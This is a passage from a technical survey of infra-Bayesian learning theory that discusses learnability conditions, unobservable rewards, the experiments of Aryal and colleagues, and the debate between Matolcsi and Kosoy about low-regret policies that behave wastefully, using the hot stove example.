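None of these papers compares its assumptions with Walley's models, but some of the conditions have close parallels. Compactness is one, though it is not enough for learning, because the interval from 0 to 1 is compact and a person who admits every prior on it learns nothing. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the mean vectors form an open simplex, which is not compact, and the priors that prevent learning approach its edge. Compactness helps the infra-Bayesian learner because a finite number of laws can approximate the whole class,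 which allows one regret bound for all of them.

The more important difference is how the learner uses the data. Kosoy's first algorithm and the one by Appel and Kosoy discard laws that fit the data badly, as likelihood thresholds do in the debate on belief inertia. Suppose each possible proportion of ill people is a separate law, and the test has a 1% error rate. After 10,000 tests, the observed share of positive results is accurate to within about 0.02, so the learner can reject every proportion that is much more than 0.02 from the truth. Generalized Bayes' rule rejects no priors, so it keeps one with a mean of 1 − 10^−10,000 for illness, which holds the upper probability close to 1.

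The parameter S has a closer parallel in near-ignorance. Kosoy's upper bound implies that average regret vanishes for any positive S, but her lower bound implies that no single horizon is long enough for every S. Setting a minimum for S therefore has much the same effect as keeping prior means at least ε away from 0 and 1. It can be a less severe restriction, though, because it excludes laws with small S without limiting how ignorant the learner is about the rest. Kosoy shows that S is 1 for a law that fixes one conditional probability, and at least 1/k for a law that fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events. For example, a law that fixes the rates of five side effects but not how they occur together has an S of at least 0.2.

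### Rewards that the learner cannot see

All these bounds assume that the learner can calculate its reward from what it observes. This assumption fails for a doctor who receives a reward of 1 for each patient who is healthy after treatment, but sees only a test result.

If every law fixes the test's error rates at 1%, the doctor can still learn. Let a negative result score 1.0102 and a positive one −0.0102. A healthy patient then scores 1 on average and an ill one scores 0, so the expected score equals the expected reward. The score is a known function of the observation, and the regret bounds apply to it. With error rates of 45%, the scores would be 5.5 and −4.5, and the doctor could still learn but would need many more patients. So the theorem on latent variables, under which the imprecise Dirichlet model cannot learn at any positive error rate, does not carry over to laws of this kind.

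The doctor's problem becomes much harder if the error rates are unknown and can differ between treatments. Suppose two treatments both lead to 70% negative results. Under one law, 90% of patients are healthy after the first treatment and 50% after the second, and under another law the reverse is true. Both laws can produce the same results. A test with 25% errors in each direction gives 70% negatives when 90% of patients are healthy. A test that is always right about healthy patients but misses 40% of ill ones also gives 70% negatives when 50% are healthy.

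No number of tests can distinguish the two laws. If the doctor uses the first treatment for a fraction q of patients, the average regret is 0.4·(1 − q) under the first law and 0.4·q under the second, so it is at least 0.2 under one of them. This class contains only two laws and no extreme priors, but it is unlearnable because the laws produce identical observations and have different best treatments.

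Kosoy and Pathak mention the related theory of partial monitoring, in which the learner's signal need not reveal its reward. A version for robust bandits would need a condition ruling out pairs of laws like the doctor's.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It handles repeated choices with finitely many outcomes, where only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. Their experiments test the maximin rule and the infra-Bayesian update, but not the algorithms described above.

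In the experiment with two arms, Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of chances. The first arm's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A Bayesian who believes that the first arm is better can lose 0.5 per round if the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm and can lose at most 0.3 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also choose the second arm, so the result favours maximin over a badly chosen prior but not over Bayesian methods in general.

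Another experiment uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second, transparent box always holds 1 dollar. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box earns 9 dollars on average and taking both earns 2. The agent chose the better policy at every level of accuracy tested, switching at 55%, where the two are equally good. It could do this because a law can make outcomes depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

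The agent does learn in the experiment with occasional losses of 1,000, where the better-paying arm is dangerous in risky worlds. The table also includes results for Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting as if it were true. The table gives the median regret and the 95th percentile, which only one run in twenty exceeded.

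| Agent | 99% of worlds risky: median | 99% of worlds risky: 95th percentile | 99% of worlds safe: median | 99% of worlds safe: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 39.6 | 40 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 144 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Bayesian, correct prior, Thompson sampling | 28.8 | 125 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky worlds | 610 | 960 | – | – |
| Same prior, Thompson sampling | 595 | 950 | – | – |

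The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the dangerous arm. If so, each pull of that arm adds 9.6 to the regret. The median infra-Bayesian run in risky worlds therefore includes one pull of the dangerous arm, and a regret of 960 means choosing it in every round.

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave rewards more often and then avoided it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. It lost about 0.4 per round throughout, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, whereas the theorems compare the learner with someone who knows only the law. If a single law allowed both safe and risky worlds, avoiding the more rewarding arm could have almost no regret by the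 theorems' standard.

The experiments therefore do not test whether regret vanishes at the rate the theorems guarantee. They also leave out lasting consequences, since a bad choice in one round never restricts the choices in the next. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step problems, continuous states and large hypothesis classes as future work.

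## When a hypothesis is too permissive to guide action

If the true law leaves most of the world unrestricted, it guarantees very little, and an agent can behave foolishly for its whole life and still have low regret. David Matolcsi gives several examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He counts losses instead of rewards, so the adversary in this section tries to maximize the agent's loss.

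### A waste that regret does not detect

In each round, the agent chooses action X or Y and then sees a 0 or a 1. Choosing Y adds 1 to the agent's loss and seeing a 1 adds 10, while choosing X or seeing a 0 adds nothing. In the real environment, the observations do not depend on the agent's actions, so Y is dominated: whatever the agent sees, it loses 1 more by choosing Y than it would have by choosing X.

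Suppose an agent plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to X after the first deviation. If the observations alternate forever, this agent wastes 1 in every round.

The policy is already a problem for a classical learner whose hypotheses each assign the same probability of a 1 to every round. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the alternating pattern soon ends, so the agent plays Y only twice on average. Its regret is tiny under the other hypotheses too, but none of them is the alternating sequence, so low regret under them does not protect the agent when that sequence occurs. A little noise in the sequence does not remove the problem. Matolcsi describes a looser version of the policy that tolerates up to √n repeated observations in a history of length n. After 10,000 observations, that allows 100 repeats, while a fair coin would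 produce about 5,000.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a completely permissive law, which covers the alternating sequence, but the flawed policy also has low regret under that law. The table gives long-run average losses per round.

| Observations | Flawed policy | Always X |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Always 1 | 10 | 10 |

To make the agent waste 1 per round, the adversary has to show a 0 in every second round, which saves the agent an average of 5 per round. An adversary that can choose every observation would show only 1s. The first 1 breaks the pattern, so the agent plays X from then on and loses 10N + 1 over N rounds. The best policy loses 10N, so the total regret is 1, however long the game lasts.

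Under stricter laws, the adversary may be unable to keep the observations alternating. For example, if the probability of a 1 must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability that the observations alternate for 20 rounds is at most 0.0008. The policy's total expected regret never exceeds about 2.2 across all laws that set the same range after X as after Y. The policy therefore learns this whole class of laws, but it still plays a dominated action forever if the observations happen to keep alternating.

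Matolcsi is too broad in stating the result for all "infra-bandits", the laws whose constraints in a round depend only on the action in that round. If a law guarantees a 0 after X and allows anything after Y, always playing X incurs no loss, while the adversary can alternate against the flawed policy and make it lose 6 per round. The original example works only if no law in the class allows the two actions to have different effects on the observations.

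### One partial law can remove the failure

A law that describes the alternating pattern is easy to write and would remove this flaw, but the agent could have the same flaw for a pattern that its laws do not describe. Matolcsi's example is a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else, so the first zeros are at positions 4, 8, 9, 12 and 16. A person could easily describe this sequence, but a machine with finitely many states cannot produce it.

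Suppose the agent plays Y for as long as it sees the square-free sequence, and X afterwards. The fraction of 1s in the sequence is 6/π², or about 0.608, so the agent's average loss is 7.08, with 6.08 from the observations and 1 from its own actions.

We can now add a law that fixes every fourth and every ninth observation at 0 and leaves the others open. The adversary can still show a 1 in two thirds of the positions, which makes any agent lose 6.67 per round. Showing the square-free sequence instead reduces this loss by 0.59 per round, but it tricks the flawed agent into losing an extra 1, so the adversary prefers it. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 per round under the new law, and no agent that learns a class containing this law can have the flaw.

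How much the law has to specify depends on the size of the flaw. The next table extends the example to other laws that hold for the same sequence. The second column gives the number of states a machine needs to track the fixed positions.

| Positions fixed at 0 | States needed | Worst loss for "always X" | Regret of the flawed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | about 0 |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 7.50 | about 0 |
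| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 36 | 6.67 | 0.41 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 900 | 6.40 | 0.68 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 44,100 | 6.27 | 0.81 |

Fixing only the multiples of 4 is not enough, because the adversary does better by showing a 1 everywhere else than by exploiting the flaw. In general, a flaw goes undetected if it adds less loss than the gap between the worst loss under the law and the loss on the real observations. A flaw that adds 0.3 to the loss per round would go undetected under every law in the table except the last.

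A designer therefore wants laws that are true and tight enough that the adversary's worst case is close to what actually happens. If one multiple of 49 turned out to be a 1, the law in the last row would be false and its guarantee would no longer apply, but the law in the row above could still be true. Including both laws protects against this, but the larger class takes longer to learn. As Matolcsi describes it, the hope of infra-Bayesianism is that a class small enough for an agent to use will contain a close enough approximation to any environment the agent is likely to meet. He thinks the class would probably have to be very broad and its laws very detailed, and he does not know how detailed.

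### A guaranteed score without the expected lesson

In *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi retells the example as a prediction task in which the agent guesses each digit of the square-free sequence. Under the law that every fourth digit is 0, an adversary that foresees the agent's guesses can make all the remaining guesses wrong, so the most the agent can guarantee is to get a quarter of the digits right. A learner with this law in its hypothesis class must eventually do at least that well.

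However, an agent can meet the guarantee without learning that every fourth digit is 0. An agent that always guesses 1 gets about 61% of the sequence right, well above the guarantee, but is wrong on every fourth digit. If it guessed 0 on those digits and 1 on the rest, it would be right about 86% of the time.

Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the pattern. Kosoy would not, because she cares about how well the agent does overall and sees particular actions only as a means to that. She adds that a wrong guess on a fourth digit might make other digits easier to predict. This is a good reason not to demand correct guesses in every environment, but it does not apply to an environment that ignores the agent's guesses. In that case, the agent loses the quarter of the digits that it could have predicted.

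### Policies that are optimal for a prior

The flawed policies so far look contrived, and a designer could try to exclude them by choosing the optimal policy for some prior instead of any policy with low regret. This sometimes works for a classical agent. If every hypothesis makes the observations independent of the agent's actions, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability, the optimal policy never plays a dominated action.

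The protection disappears once some hypotheses allow actions to matter. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a Morse code message promising a thousand rounds of 0 if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the reward does not come, and a new message makes the same offer for round 10,000, and so on. Suppose the prior favours hypotheses in which one of these promises is true, and no other hypothesis makes such messages likely. Each message is then strong evidence for the next promise. If the agent gives that promise a probability of 1/2, it keeps complying for roughly the first 18% of its effective lifetime.

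An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. It reasons that an unrestricted adversary would have shown a string of 1s instead of a message with so many 0s, so some law must have required the message. The laws in its class that require the message also require the adversary to keep the promise. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this mistake, since a law under which the message is true need not be simpler than one under which the opposite is true. Matolcsi points out that a simplicity prior might help a classical agent in the same way, so this would not be an advantage specific to infra-Bayesianism.

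### The hot stove

An agent can learn a law about one regularity, such as that a hot stove burns, without modelling the rest of the world. Matolcsi objects that the law's guarantee still depends on everything else that happens. In his example, an agent that has often burned its hand and knows the law avoids the stove on a rainy day. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The day is now better than an adversary should have allowed, so the agent's guarantee no longer gives it a reason to avoid the stove.

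The losses from the first example show why. Let Y stand for touching the stove, which adds a loss of 1, and let a 1 stand for a bad day, which adds a loss of 10. Under the law, the stove always burns but the weather can be anything, so the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is 10 per day. If half of the days are good, the agent loses 5 per day by leaving the stove alone and 6 by touching it every day, both far below 10. Low regret requires avoiding the stove only in a world where nearly every day is bad.

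Matolcsi calls his story somewhat unfair, because the problem arises only when the laws in the class leave enough good things unexplained. If another law explains most of the good days, the gap between the worst case and reality shrinks, and touching the stove produces regret again.

### Laws that cap the average loss

One proposal is to add a cap to the law, so that the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per day. With a cap of 5 in the example, an agent that avoids the stove is guaranteed to lose at most 5, so touching it every day, at a loss of 6, produces a regret of 1. The designer does not need to know the right cap, because the class can include a law for each of many values of c.

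It is hard to specify the period over which to take the average. A law could require at least 35 good days in every 100, but runs of good and bad days may keep getting longer, as with the first section's coin with doubling runs. A run of 128 bad days would break that law, and later runs would break the corresponding law for every longer period. That would leave the agent with the law that has no cap.

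A cap on the average since the first day would still hold through the doubling runs. If tails are bad days, at no point in that sequence have more than two thirds of the days so far been bad. But stating this law requires a count that can grow without limit, so Kosoy's learnability proof for laws with finitely many states does not cover it. The cap is also loose after a long good run, when only about a third of the days have been bad.

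The remaining option is to cap the loss over the agent's whole life. Matolcsi's agents discount the future, so a loss t rounds ahead counts only γ^t as much as a loss now, where γ is slightly below 1. Such an agent cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds, its effective lifetime, so a lifetime cap must depend on γ. But learnability concerns how regret behaves under a fixed law as γ approaches 1, and a law that depends on γ changes as γ does.

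Matolcsi illustrates the danger with a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. However patient the agent is, testing this law would take half its effective lifetime. That is 5,000 burns in 10,000 rounds for γ = 0.9999, and 500,000 burns in a million rounds for γ = 0.999999. If the law is false, an agent that tests it wastes half its life, and if the law is true, an agent that never tests it misses the gold, so no policy has vanishing regret in both cases. If the limit were instead fixed at 10,000 burns, the test would take 1% of a lifetime of a million rounds, and an ever smaller share as γ approached 1.

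This rules out admitting every law that depends on γ, but a cap on the weather is a milder case. If the agent cannot affect the weather, it has nothing to test, because leaving the stove alone is best under every cap. A designer could admit such caps and no other laws that depend on γ. The theorem about optimal policies would then need a new proof, since the existing proof keeps each law fixed as the horizon grows. The designer would also have to know in advance that the stove has no effect on the weather, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

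### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy replied in the comments on the essay that the agent in the story is exploring, not celebrating. It touches the stove to test hypotheses under which doing so is sometimes useful, and no agent can learn without such tests. She added that people who mixed chemicals may also have looked foolish to their neighbours, but their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines.

Matolcsi replied that his agent had already finished exploring. It had seen the stove burn its hand many times, and he finds it strange that good weather would remove the guarantee. Kosoy conceded that low regret does not imply that the agent will leave the stove alone. She expects the algorithms people would use in practice to behave better than the guarantee requires. A typical one picks a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, so the agent would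 touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis.

A hypothesis can also have several optimal policies, some of them wasteful, as Kosoy illustrates with an example much like the stove. Suppose a bad day gives a loss of 1, touching the stove gives a loss of 0.1, and the law allows any weather. Never touching the stove is optimal, but so is touching it only after a good day, because the adversary never sends a good day and the agent never has to act on that part of its plan. Kosoy suggested separating the two by adding a little noise to the law. Good days then happen occasionally by accident, touching the stove after them is a pure loss, and only the first policy remains optimal. She calls a policy "robustly optimal" if it is the limit of optimal policies for the noisy law as the noise shrinks to zero.

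Her first idea was to require that a learner converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law. She withdrew it because several laws can be true at once, a stricter one inside a looser one, and in general no policy is optimal for all of them. Requiring only a robustly optimal policy under some stricter version of the true law would allow the odd policy, because under one stricter version of "any weather", touching the stove after a good day brings another good day, and the odd policy is the right one.

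The difficulty disappears if the law makes the weather independent of the agent's actions. Never touching the stove is then the only robustly optimal policy under every stricter version. Kosoy was unsure whether the requirement is consistent for such laws. She guessed that it is if the agent can make random choices that the adversary cannot observe, but that assumption would rule out laws that describe at least some versions of Newcomb's problem.

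Her tentative conclusion was that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because a rich enough prior always includes some way that touching it could help. An agent with a perfect model of its surroundings would have no need to, but it would also never find an outcome better than it expected. This argument justifies occasional touches that become rarer over time, but not touching the stove every day, which the regret bound also permits when the weather is good. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who relies on the bound alone, but not to someone who can examine the algorithm.

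Kosoy considered the worry that a useful class of laws would be too detailed for any real agent, and replied that it seems natural to expect a prior that is both rich and practical to compute with. A prior over all programs that run within a time limit almost qualifies, but it is impractical because certain computational problems are presumed to be hard. She also cited deep learning, in which simple algorithms succeed across many domains, as a sign that this success has a mathematical explanation, probably in the form of such a prior. An agent could widen its range further by representing hypotheses symbolically, as people do. These are reasons to think that a suitable class exists, but they do not determine which laws belong in it. The later regret bounds by Appel and Kosoy also leave that choice to the designer.
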